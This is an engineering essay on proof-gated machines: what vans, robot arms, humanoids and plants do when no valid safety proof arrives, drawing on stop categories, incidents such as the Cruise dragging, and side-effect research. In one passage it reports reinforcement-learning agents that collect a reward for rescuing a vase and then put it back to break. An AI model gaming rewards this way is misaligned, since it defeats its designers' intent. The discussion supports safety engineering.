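# What a Proof-Gated Device Should Do When No Valid Proof Arrives

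## Proof-gated devices and the ways a proof can fail to arrive

A proof-gated device is a machine whose actuators (motors, brakes, valves, heaters) obey a command only after a small program has checked a mathematical proof that the command meets a stated safety condition. The machine might be a delivery van, a warehouse robot, a drone or the controller of a chemical plant. This design is attractive because nobody has to trust the system that generates the commands, which may well be a large neural network that nobody understands in detail.

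When a command arrives without a valid proof, the device refuses it, as designed, but the machine still does something. It may keep rolling, brake, hover or release its load, and each of these can injure people. An attacker who can cause refusals can therefore cause physical events. So the designer has to choose a fallback in advance, which is what the machine does when it has no accepted proof for a new command.

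Take a van driving at 50 km/h that needs a fresh command ten times a second. Its loop runs like this:

1. A controller proposes a command, say "steer two degrees left and hold this speed for the next tenth of a second".
2. A prover searches for a proof that the command is safe and attaches it. The attached data is the certificate (the word means the proof itself, and has nothing to do with the digital certificates that identify websites).
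3. A checker works out from the command and the sensor readings which statement needs proving, goes through the certificate step by step, and accepts or refuses.
4. If the checker accepts, the actuators carry out the command. The sensors take new readings and the loop begins again.

In its simplest form, the statement is that for every state *s* that fits the sensor readings, and every state *s′* that the model of the van allows from *s* within the next tenth of a second under command *u*, *s′* satisfies the safety condition. The checker has to form this statement itself, because otherwise a prover could submit a correct proof of something irrelevant.

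The arrangement works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, while Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a 300-line Python verifier that runs in linear time. So the prover can be huge, opaque, even hostile, and people need to trust only the checker, the safety condition, the sensors and the model. But a search through an exponentially large space has no dependable finishing time. One safe command may get its proof in a millisecond and another after a minute, which is too late for the van.

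### From programs to machines

The idea began with software. Running an outside program inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, can improve speed, but a faulty program can corrupt everything around it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) described a scheme in which the kernel's makers publish a safety policy and each program comes with a formal proof that it complies. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the method in three stages. The producer compiles the program and proves that it obeys the policy (certification), the receiving computer checks the proof (validation), and the computer then runs the program any number of times with no further safety checks (execution). One of his examples is a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up a list of integers, with a proof that it reads only memory it may safely read.

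Proof-carrying authentication later attached the proof to the request instead of the program. *Theorem-Carrying Transactions* (2024) describes it as a scheme in which every request to a server carries a proof that the rules permit it. This is closer to how a proof-gated machine works, since a command is a kind of request.

In both schemes a refusal does little harm, because the program does not run, the computer is unchanged, and the sender can fix the proof and try again later. A moving van, however, is still travelling at 14 metres per second after a refusal.

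Proofs about machines can also go out of date. Necula's proof concerns a piece of code, which stays the same between validation and execution. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that an operating system record which proofs it has checked, so that each program needs checking only once. But a proof about a van at a particular place and speed is out of date within a fraction of a second. The van needs 36,000 new proofs for an hour's driving, and something could go wrong with each one.

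Then there is the model. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, warned that theorems are only as good as the models behind them, and that proof can constrain physical systems only probabilistically. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over *n* steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an hour of the van's driving and an ε of one in a million, that comes to about 96.5%. (It is a floor. A model can be wrong without anyone getting hurt.)

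In 2013, Omohundro suggested shutdown as "a general fallback strategy" for when the guarantee fails. Systems would turn themselves off whenever some feature of their environment left tightly specified bounds. He had in mind early autonomous systems in severely restricted surroundings, running on specified hardware with specified resources. Switching off a computer in a room is usually harmless.

Ten years later Tegmark and Omohundro extended the proof requirement to hardware with what they call provable contracts, in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the action happens. They want drones, robots, graphics processors and DNA synthesisers to refuse to work without a proof of safety. A DNA synthesiser or a grounded drone without a proof may sit idle, but a drone in the air has to come down somehow. The paper does not specify how, although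 it envisages checking proofs in real time while actions are under way. Tegmark and Omohundro do see a related danger in hardware that disables itself when it detects tampering. They write that this response "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector", meaning a way for an attacker to take the machine out of use.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the fallback its own specification. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that issues a proof certificate. In their self-driving car example, a backup system (possibly several, in levels) maintains a smaller core specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors check during the drive whether the main system's assumptions still hold and trigger the backup action ahead of time if they do not. The example is only a sketch, but it requires engineers to specify and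 model the fallback, whereas Omohundro treats it as an off switch.

### What "deny" leaves open

The standard rule in computer security is to refuse a request that lacks proper credentials. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it as "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles in 1975. A system should deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it, rather than allow access by default and list the exceptions. They reasoned that if the designer forgets a case, a system that denies by default turns away a legitimate user and the error soon comes to light, whereas one that permits by default lets the wrong person in and quite possibly nobody notices. The rule treats refusal as the safe outcome, which it generally is for a file on a disk.

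Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a commentary on the list, illustrates the rule with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and people inside may use only in an emergency. The door denies entry by default, but if it also stayed locked against people leaving, a fire could kill everyone inside. "Deny by default" does not settle whether the door should fail locked or unlocked, because that depends on what is happening on either side of it.

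For the van, "deny" means that the actuators do not carry out the unproved command, but it does not specify what they do instead. The motor controller could repeat the last accepted command, so that the van holds its speed and steering angle into the next bend. It could also send zero torque and let the van coast, brake hard in the lane, or run a stored fallback plan that the checker accepted earlier. A specification that stops at "deny by default" leaves this choice to whoever wired the motor controller. Braking is also a command, so a strict gate would require a proof for it too, even though proofs have stopped arriving.

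Safety means that the risk of harm stays acceptable, and availability means that the machine does its job when someone needs it. A car with worn brakes that starts every morning is available but unsafe. A car's refusal to start in its garage reduces only availability, but abruptly losing drive in the fast lane of a motorway also reduces safety.

A safe state is a condition of the device *and its surroundings* in which the risk stays acceptable for a stated time. Fail-safe design sends the machine to such a state, usually a stop, when something breaks: the gas valve in a boiler closes when the flame goes out. Fail-operational design keeps the essential function going after a failure, at least until the machine can reach a safe state. The emergency lights in a stairwell switch to batteries during a power cut because people still have to walk down the stairs. (Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe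 defaults" concern permissions, not the physical state of a machine, so a gate can follow their rule perfectly and still not be fail-safe in the engineer's sense.)

### Five ways to be without a valid proof

Every failure of the loop leaves the actuator without permission to move as commanded. But the causes differ a good deal, and so do the conclusions a designer may build into the device's response.

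Sometimes no proof arrives. If a command arrives without a certificate, the controller and the communication link evidently work, and the prover has probably failed or stopped without finding a proof. If nothing arrives, the device cannot distinguish between a crashed controller, a cut cable, a jammed radio and a controller with no new command to propose. It also cannot infer from silence whether it is safe to proceed, and silence counts as a fault only after some deadline has passed.

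A late proof arrives after the deadline for its command. Before it arrives, no one can tell whether it is late or will never come, so the device has to begin its fallback without knowing which. A late proof shows that the controller, the prover and the link are working, if slowly. If the proof is sound, the command was safe in the situation from which the prover started, but this is no evidence that the command is safe now. After a delay of 0.3 seconds, the van is four metres further on and may be level with the cyclist who was comfortably ahead of it.

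A rejected proof shows only that the steps in the certificate do not establish the statement they were meant to prove. The command may be dangerous, but there are other possible causes. Noise or an attacker may have altered the certificate on its way, and Necula observed that most attempts to tamper with a program or its proof end in a validation error. The prover may have made a mistake that a better prover would avoid. The sensor readings may have changed, so that the certificate is a correct proof about an earlier moment. Or the model may be too coarse. If it allows the door of any parked car to open at any time, then "drive past the parked car" has no proof, even when the car is empty and locked.

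The checker cannot tell which of these happened, because deciding whether a statement is true is harder than checking a proof of it. Proof-carrying authentication exists for this reason. *Theorem-Carrying Transactions* explains that the authentication logic is undecidable, so no program can determine for every request whether the rules permit it. The server therefore only checks the proof that the sender supplies. A safety condition for a machine can be just as hard to decide if its author writes it in an expressive enough logic.

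A proof-gated device can make two errors: blocking a safe command (a false refusal) or passing an unsafe one (a false acceptance). Necula noted that in the few cases where altered code still passes validation, the altered code is also safe. Tampering alone therefore cannot produce a false acceptance if the checker and the safety policy are sound, but nothing in the method limits the number of false refusals. This makes an acceptance strong evidence of safety (relative to the model) and a refusal only weak evidence of danger. A van that treats every rejection as an emergency will brake hard when radio static causes a rejection. A rejection does show that a message came through and the checker is running, so there may be time to submit a corrected proof.

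An expired proof is one that the checker accepted but whose validity window, the time or number of control steps during which the device may use it, has run out. The device still has good information about the recent past: the command was safe, and the whole chain worked when the window opened. The guarantee ends when the window closes, although danger may not begin then, because a prudent designer sets the window short. A proof can also stop applying before its window closes if the surroundings leave the range it assumed, as when a van whose proof assumed a dry road hits ice. Omohundro's shutdown rule and the monitors of Dalrymple and colleagues both address that situation.

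The reason for a missing renewal is harder to establish. Tegmark and Omohundro use expiry deliberately in a kill switch for AI systems. The hardware needs a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, and the issuer can shut everything down by halting the supply. The hardware cannot distinguish a token that the issuer withholds from one stuck in a faulty network, even though only the withheld token is an order to stop.

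The checker itself can fail, through a crash or a loss of power, and a valid proof may be waiting in its input queue when it does. The failure therefore gives no information about the command, the prover or the road. Because the checker can no longer check new proofs, the device can run only something that the checker passed earlier, or something simple enough to need no checker. Another component has to detect the failure, commonly a watchdog, which is a timer that triggers a response unless a regular signal resets it.

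A checker can also fail while still sending its regular signal. Omohundro mentions that a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory, and a flipped bit in the wrong place would turn a refusal into an acceptance. He cites an old remedy from the Univac I, a vacuum-tube computer that performed every computation on two arithmetic units so that engineers could compare the results. Running two checkers would expose a fault in the same way when they disagreed, but it would not show which checker was faulty.

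### How far such devices exist in 2026

Researchers have built gates of this kind for software agents, AI systems that send documents, pay bills or make bookings through other programs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a machine-checked proof before each such operation. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses "proof" more loosely, to mean a replayable record of what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result. Wang, of the company Ond Holdings, evaluated a reference implementation on 96 traces of agent activity expanded from 24 test cases, a small trial that involved no physical machines. Wang also distinguishes gates that can hold an action until someone approves it from gates that only receive the evidence afterwards. This distinction applies to machines too, because a gate of the second kind could record a steering command but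 could not stop the wheels from turning.

Hardware appears to be further behind. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro still listed a practical framework for provably compliant hardware, from locks and motors to DNA synthesisers, among their open challenge problems. Most of the evidence on physical fallbacks comes from older safety engineering, where the trigger is a failed sensor, a lost signal or a tripped limit, and no proof checker is involved. That evidence should transfer well to the physical half of the problem, because a van's stopping distance does not depend on why it is stopping. It is much less useful for questions specific to proofs, such as how often a working prover misses its deadline or how many safe commands a sound checker rejects.

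## Working out what stopping in the middle of a task would do

Before choosing a fallback, a designer needs to know what the machine does when it gets no further command. The designer can find out by splitting the task into phases and working out, for each one, the state of the machine and its surroundings after a second, a minute, an hour and a day without a command. The longer intervals matter because a stop can be harmless at first and become dangerous later, as when a van stops on a railway crossing and a train approaches.

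For each phase of the task, the designer lists the sources of energy (anything moving, raised, hot, under pressure or electrically charged), the load, the people within reach, and any traffic or other machines that depend on the device continuing to work or getting out of the way.

### An arm holding a heavy part over a person

Suppose an arm lifts a 40 kg gear housing from a rack, carries it over a bench where a technician is working, and lowers it onto a set of studs. At one point the housing passes 1.2 metres above the technician's back. If the gripper lets go there, the housing hits the technician at 17 km/h, with about 470 joules of energy. The fall takes half a second, which is too short for almost anyone to get clear.

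Whether the gripper lets go depends on hardware details that "stop on refusal" does not specify. While the power is on, the motors of a typical arm hold the last position. If the power fails, the motors go slack and the joints sag slightly before spring-loaded brakes clamp them. The gripper may behave differently. An electromagnet releases a steel part as soon as the current stops, a vacuum cup holds until enough air has leaked in, and a gripper held shut by springs keeps holding without power.

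| Phase | No new command, power on | Power lost | After minutes or hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the housing | Arm halts, empty | Brakes hold the arm | Arm blocks the bench |
| Lifting it off the rack | Housing hangs just above the rack | A magnet drops it a few centimetres | A vacuum cup may leak |
| Carrying it over the technician | Housing hangs over a person | A magnet drops it 1.2 metres | Motors heat up, a vacuum cup may leak |
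| Lowering it onto the studs | Housing sits crooked on the studs | Housing may tip | A trapped hand stays trapped |
| Moving away | Arm halts, empty | Brakes hold the arm | Arm blocks the bench |

Holding still during the lowering phase can injure the technician. If the housing has caught the technician's hand, a motor that holds its position keeps pressing on it, and locked brakes prevent a colleague from pushing the arm away. The designer therefore needs to provide a way to release the load without a fresh proof.

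Much of this checklist is ordinary practice for fixed arms. The industrial robot standard already covers position holding, payload settings and protection from unexpected start-up, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. A proof gate changes the timing of stops. A conventional protective stop typically happens because someone has walked into the robot's area, so its designer knows roughly what the scene looks like. A missing proof can stop the arm in any phase of the task, and may well do so most often in the worst one, since proofs are likely to be hardest to find when people are close and the load is awkward.

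### Machines that fall over

A fixed arm stays up when its brakes lock, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its stance to remain upright. Cutting its power at once (a category 0 stop in the standards) makes it fall within a second or two. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass is a metre off the ground releases roughly 600 joules in the fall, more than the dropped gear housing.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company's engineers added a safety controller outside its humanoid robot, Digit, and that the robot fell when communication with it failed. They later put a safety controller on board and added a controlled stop, in which Digit comes to rest before the power goes off. Digit makes the same stop if it loses communication. The fall is the closest thing in the record to a proof-gated machine injuring someone because it went without proofs, though the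 company does not report that anyone was hurt. A proof checker at the far end of a radio link could cause the same kind of fall.

Designers of such robots do not yet have a finished standard to follow. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft covers only workplaces that restrict or exclude the public. According to BSI, ISO's British counterpart, older standards do not fill the gap because the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines and the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around. Work on the new standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting.

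It is uncertain how dangerous the falls are. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor's article, warns that a fall may be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. That must depend on the hazard and on who is nearby. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which manufacturers knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. But early users still mostly keep people away from these robots, so the lack of known injuries is little evidence of what would happen if a robot lost power next to someone.

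### Parts that have to keep running

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat because the fission products in it are still decaying. This decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power at shutdown, a little over 1% after an hour, and about 0.5% after a day. In a large reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour.

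In March 2011 an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the three operating reactors shut down as designed. A tsunami then flooded most of the emergency power supply. Cooling failed, and all three cores melted over the next few days.

Chemical plants have the same problem on a smaller scale. A vessel containing a heat-producing reaction needs its stirrer and cooling water until the reaction is over. Without them, the contents warm up, which speeds up the reaction and produces heat even faster. So "no accepted proof, no command" can be the right rule for the pump that feeds in raw material but disastrous for the pump that supplies cooling water. The designer has to consider each actuator separately, since one stop signal to the whole plant would halt both pumps.

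Closing a valve quickly can do damage because the liquid behind it also has to stop. The pressure rises by roughly ρ*c*Δ*v*, where ρ is the liquid's density, *c* is the speed at which pressure waves travel through the pipe, and Δ*v* is the change in flow speed. For water moving at 2 metres per second in a long steel pipe, with *c* around 1,200 metres per second, the rise is about 2.4 million pascals, or 24 times atmospheric pressure. That is enough to burst a weak joint, so an emergency shutdown may need to close the valve over several seconds, and the valve still needs commands during that time.

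In all these cases, stopping harms whatever relied on the function, such as the fuel that relied on the pump or the reaction vessel that relied on the stirrer. A list that covers only the machine's own energy and load will miss this harm. A ventilation fan, for instance, stores almost no energy, but stopping it endangers people if it supplies air to an occupied tunnel.

### Blocking the road for hours

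On the night of 4 July 2026, driverless Waymo taxis got stuck in traffic as crowds left a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed a tow. Accounts differ on how many cars were involved. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stranded cars and quoted a witness who saw about 20, while Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put the figure at around a dozen. Waymo said "several". No account gives the number of batteries that went flat or their charge at the start of the evening.

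A taxi that waits in a queue has done nothing wrong, and for the first few minutes waiting is surely the safest thing it can do. But its computers, sensors and heating go on drawing power. The time for which a vehicle can safely wait is

*T* = (*E* − *E*ₘ) / *P*

where *E* is the energy left in the battery, *E*ₘ the energy it needs to drive to a proper parking place, and *P* the power it draws while stationary. If the van has 12 kilowatt-hours left, needs 2 of them to get off the road and uses 3 kilowatts while it waits, *T* is three hours and twenty minutes. After that it can still sit there, but it can no longer clear the road under its own power. A specification that lists "stationary, hazard lights on" as a safe state should therefore state *T* as well.

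One stopped vehicle can also stop others. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a report that other robotaxis queued behind a disabled Waymo at a junction instead of driving round it, and that ordinary cars lined up behind them far into the Presidio, a large park. One by one, the human drivers realised that the cars ahead were not going to move and overtook them. San Francisco had a similar jam during a power cut the previous December.

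*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that staff and local authorities took several hours to clear the cars. Many people in the area reported losing phone service, and Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few if 100 cars get stuck at once. None of the reports establishes that lost connections caused the stoppages that night. If a designer assumes that somebody will come within ten minutes, that is an assumption about the whole fleet, and it is most likely to fail when many vehicles stop for the same reason.

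No one reported an injury from the gridlock. Obstruction is easy to leave out of a safety case because it rarely injures people directly, but it can cause harm by delaying an ambulance.

### Moving again after the stop

Concern about blocking the road contributed to the worst accident in the history of Cruise, another driverless taxi company. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the accident from the car's data. Its analysis is attached to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) made public. Exponent relied on Cruise's records and did not have time to evaluate all of the car's software, but its account of the sequence of events is unusually precise.

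On the evening of 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to the Cruise car. The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, and it would have had to request braking at that moment to avoid her completely. It began to brake and steer only 0.25 seconds before contact, and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent thought an ordinary human driver would probably have hit her as well.

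The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again at 1.83 seconds. It was pulling over to the edge of the road, a manoeuvre Cruise had designed to bring a car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The car never detected that the pedestrian was underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. At 5.8 seconds, the software detected that the left rear wheel had not turned in step with the others. It treated this as a fault and ordered an immediate stop, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

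Exponent traced the second movement to an error about where the impact had occurred. Just before contact, the lidar (a laser scanner) detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software classified the impact as a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its rule for a side collision was to move out of the way of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule allowed it to stop, but its map also had the edge of that lane wrong. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have felt the bump and not driven on without looking.

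Cruise's engineers had evidently asked what stopping in a traffic lane would do, and had reasonably concluded that it would leave the car in the way, where others might run into it. They had no adequate answer for a stop with somebody under the car. On 7 November Cruise recalled the software, and the notice quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as an attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

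A proof gate might have prevented this, depending on which states the proof had to cover. If the checker had accepted the software's estimate that the pedestrian was beside the car, there would have been a sound proof that pulling over would hit nobody. But the statement to be proved is supposed to cover every state that fits the sensor readings, and after a collision with something the car has lost track of, those states include a person under the wheels. Pulling over would then have had no proof, and the car would have stayed where it was. Refusal would have been correct here because the dangerous command was itself a fallback.

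Process plants face the same danger when they restart. In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped liquid into a distillation column for about three hours without drawing any off, while a faulty gauge showed a harmless level. The column overfilled, liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. During a restart, levels and temperatures pass through ranges that they never reach in normal running, and operators rely on instruments that may not yet be working properly after the shutdown. A plant that trips unnecessarily ten times a year also has to restart ten times, so the expected harm from each false refusal should include the risk of the restart.

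### When "doing nothing" begins

Stopping can do harm through stored energy, the loss of a function that others depend on, obstruction, and whatever happens when the machine moves again. A gate acts only on what its specification covers, so the designer has to find out whether the specification covers these harms.

A natural candidate comes from the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme set out to build what it calls a gatekeeper, which checks proof certificates about an AI system before the system goes to work. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wants specifications to make demands about events in the world, for instance that some formally defined kind of harm is very unlikely to take place. One of the examples counts harm only if it would not have occurred had the AI done nothing. (ARIA (2025) has since widened the programme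 beyond the control of physical systems, but anyone who writes a specification for a machine may be tempted by the same clause.)

Write *H*(*a*) for "harm follows if the device does *a*". The gate then requires a proof that

P( *H*(*a*) and not *H*(nothing) ) ≤ ε

for some small ε. There is a good reason for the second half. Without it, the van would need a proof that nobody comes to harm on the road at all, and no such proof exists while other people are driving. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, make the general case: they show that any definition of harm based only on what actually happens will fail to identify harmful actions in some situations. They define harm with causal models instead, which allow a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

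But the formula does not specify when "nothing" begins. Suppose the arm is over the technician again, with an electromagnetic gripper that loses current when a proof fails. If "nothing" begins now, refusing the command is the same as doing nothing, so the condition for counting the harm becomes "*H*(nothing) and not *H*(nothing)". This is a contradiction, so its probability is zero whatever falls on the technician. Under this reading, a refusal can never count as harmful.

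If "nothing" is taken to start before the task, the housing would still be on its rack and the technician would be unhurt, so the drop counts. That starting point is the better choice in this case, but it gives the wrong answer when the machine has done some good since then. Suppose an arm with a spring-closed gripper catches a part falling towards the technician, and then opens the gripper. If the arm had done nothing from the beginning, the part would have hit the technician anyway, so letting go does not count.

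| Event | "Nothing" begins now | "Nothing" began before the task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal makes the arm drop its housing on the technician | Not counted | Counted |
| Arm catches a falling part, then lets it go | Counted | Not counted |
| Robotaxi waits until its battery is flat and blocks the road | Not counted | Counted |
| Cruise car drags the pedestrian | Counted | Counted |
| Refusal stops a ventilator that has kept a patient alive for a week | Not counted | Not counted |

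The ventilator row is the most worrying. Stopping the ventilator now is "doing nothing", and if it had done nothing all week the patient would already be dead, so the death doesn't show up as a difference from either starting point. We would get the right answer here by comparing with what would have happened if the device had never been there and the hospital had used another ventilator. But that requires a model of what the hospital would have done, which is far harder to write down than a model of a ventilator.

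Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, had met this choice some years earlier. They wanted to discourage side effects such as broken vases without listing every one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step the reward

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁ ; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

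where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the new state *s*ₜ₊₁ lies from a baseline state *s*′ₜ₊₁, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines: the state at the start, the state if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state if it had done nothing in place of its latest action only (the stepwise baseline). "Nothing" means an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

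They tested the baselines in tiny grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as baseline, agents under the two more refined versions of the penalty took the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it, which would be an irreversible change. In another, the belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. With "nothing since the start" as baseline, many of the agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put it back to be smashed, just as the arm catches the part and lets it go. The stepwise baseline avoided both kinds of behaviour. These tests are enough to show that the other two baselines can fail, but they used toy worlds with a perfect simulator, so they are poor evidence that the stepwise method would work on a real machine.

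The stepwise baseline has a drawback common to every "nothing from now" rule, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. The same problem arises for the van on a bend, where a lot of bad steering would be no worse than not steering at all.

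Part of the remedy is how they handle delayed effects. They compare what happens if the agent takes an action and then does nothing more with what happens if it does nothing from the start. For the command that moves the housing from an empty stretch of bench to a point above the technician, the housing falls on a person if the arm makes the move and then does nothing more, and on the bench if the arm never makes the move. This difference counts against the move itself, one step before the dangerous stop, when refusing would still do little harm. This is the right time for a gate to refuse, since once the housing is above the technician there may be no harmless option left to prove.

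Predicting what would happen if a device stopped mid-task in traffic means predicting a range of possible outcomes. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a test environment for side effects, does this by simulating many runs with the agent and many without it, then comparing the two distributions. It also notes that this takes a lot of computation and that every baseline has some disadvantage. A van with a tenth of a second per command could hardly run such a comparison on the road, so its designers would have to do most of it in advance, phase by phase.

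For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better definition of "doing nothing", such as following the road, though they add that this is hard to define independently of the task. A van's designer knows the task, so they can use the planned fallback as the baseline, such as braking gently and staying in lane. Steering that is worse than the fallback then counts as harm. But the fallback still scores zero when compared with itself, even if it leaves the van on a railway crossing. It needs limits that don't depend on any baseline, such as a maximum impact energy on a person or a maximum time the van may block a road.

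## Choosing between stopping and continuing in a reduced mode

Once a designer knows what a stop would do in each phase of the task, they can choose from four kinds of fallback. In a passive stop, springs, friction or gravity bring the machine to rest without help from its computers. In a controlled stop, the motors stay on briefly to bring it to rest in an orderly way. A manoeuvre to a safe place, such as a landing or a drive to the hard shoulder, takes longer, and the machine's sensors and steering have to keep working throughout. Some machines have to keep operating on spare equipment, perhaps in a reduced mode.

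A fallback that does more depends on more equipment surviving the failure, so it makes sense to choose the simplest one that is safe. The answers to four questions determine which one that is.

1. Is there a safe state at all? If there is none, as with a ventilator whose patient cannot breathe alone, the device has to keep working, and somebody has to pay for the spare equipment.
2. Can the device reach the safe state from every phase of its task? If a phase offers no way out, the designer can redesign the task, or have the gate demand a proof of the whole phase before the device enters it.
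3. How long does the state stay safe, and will help arrive before then? If help may come too late, the stop is only the first half of a fallback and needs a second half.
4. What does the device need to get there? If it can do without power, network and checker, a passive stop is enough. If it needs power for a second or two, it needs a controlled stop. If it has to see and steer, it needs a manoeuvre, and the sensors, steering and power supply must survive whatever went wrong.

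The right choice depends on the failure as well as the phase. A van whose prover is slow still has its cameras, steering and brakes and can drive to a lay-by, but a van that has lost its main power supply may only be able to brake. Most devices therefore need several fallbacks, with the simplest kept for when the others fail.

The second question is easy to get wrong because a machine can be within all its limits and still have no way to stay there. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep obeying the rules forever. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because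 no controller can stop it from hitting the wall in about 14 milliseconds.

The safe set depends on the fallback controller, so the choice of fallback also limits what the device may do in normal operation. If the van's only fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres of clear road at 50 km/h, compared with 12 metres if it may brake at 8 m/s². Gentler braking is easier on passengers and the driver behind, but the van has to keep further from obstacles.

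A stopped state may stay safe for only a limited time, as in the 2013 Lac-Mégantic disaster in Canada. A crew member had parked an oil train on a slope with too few handbrakes set and a running locomotive supplying air to its air brakes. After a fire on the locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down. Air leaked out of the brakes, and about an hour later the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

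### The engineers' vocabulary for stopping

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* gives the usual definitions of the first two. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once, which the standard calls an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop is controlled, and the motors use power to bring the machine to rest before the power is cut. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

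An uncontrolled stop could take the arm with the gear housing off its programmed path. According to a robot manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, this can happen in a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to the path. The robot maker ABB uses the motors to brake and cuts their power after about one second, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

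A category 1 stop guarantees that the power will be cut, but not that the drive will brake. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches the category to a drive function called SS1-t, where the *t* stands for time. The drive brakes, and the power goes off when a timer expires, whether or not the machine has stopped. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* adds that braking by the control system is not safety-relevant. So if the drive fails to brake, the machine runs on until the timer expires and then coasts. A designer who needs the braking to work has to specify a function that monitors it.

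A category 2 stop is attractive for a proof gate because the device can resume as soon as a corrected proof arrives. Sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* warns that category 2 may not be used for a shutdown in the event of danger. That is correct for emergency stops, for which IEC 60204-1 permits only categories 0 and 1. Robot standards also allow category 2 for protective stops, provided that a separate safety function checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. For the arm over the technician, a monitored category 2 stop suits a rejected proof, and a category 1 stop suits a checker that has stopped working. If the mains supply fails, the arm gets a category 0 stop regardless of the designer's choice.

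Process plants build the same choice into their valves. In a typical control valve, a spring pushes one way and compressed air pushes the other, so the spring moves the valve if the air fails. The spring shuts a fail-closed valve, which suits fuel and raw material, and opens a fail-open valve, which suits cooling water. A third design stays in its last position, though it may drift if the pressure in the pipe is high.

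Trip circuits also come in two forms. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, current flows all the time and the plant shuts down when the current stops, so a cut wire causes a shutdown. In an energise-to-trip circuit, the shutdown needs a current, so a cut wire disables the shutdown without warning unless something monitors the wiring. Engineers accept that drawback where a spurious trip is itself dangerous, as with a fire-extinguishing system that floods a room with carbon dioxide.

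A proof gate trips when accepted proofs stop arriving, as a de-energise-to-trip circuit trips when it loses current. An energise-to-trip gate would permit every command by default, which defeats the purpose of a gate. If spurious trips are dangerous, it is better to change what the device does when it trips.

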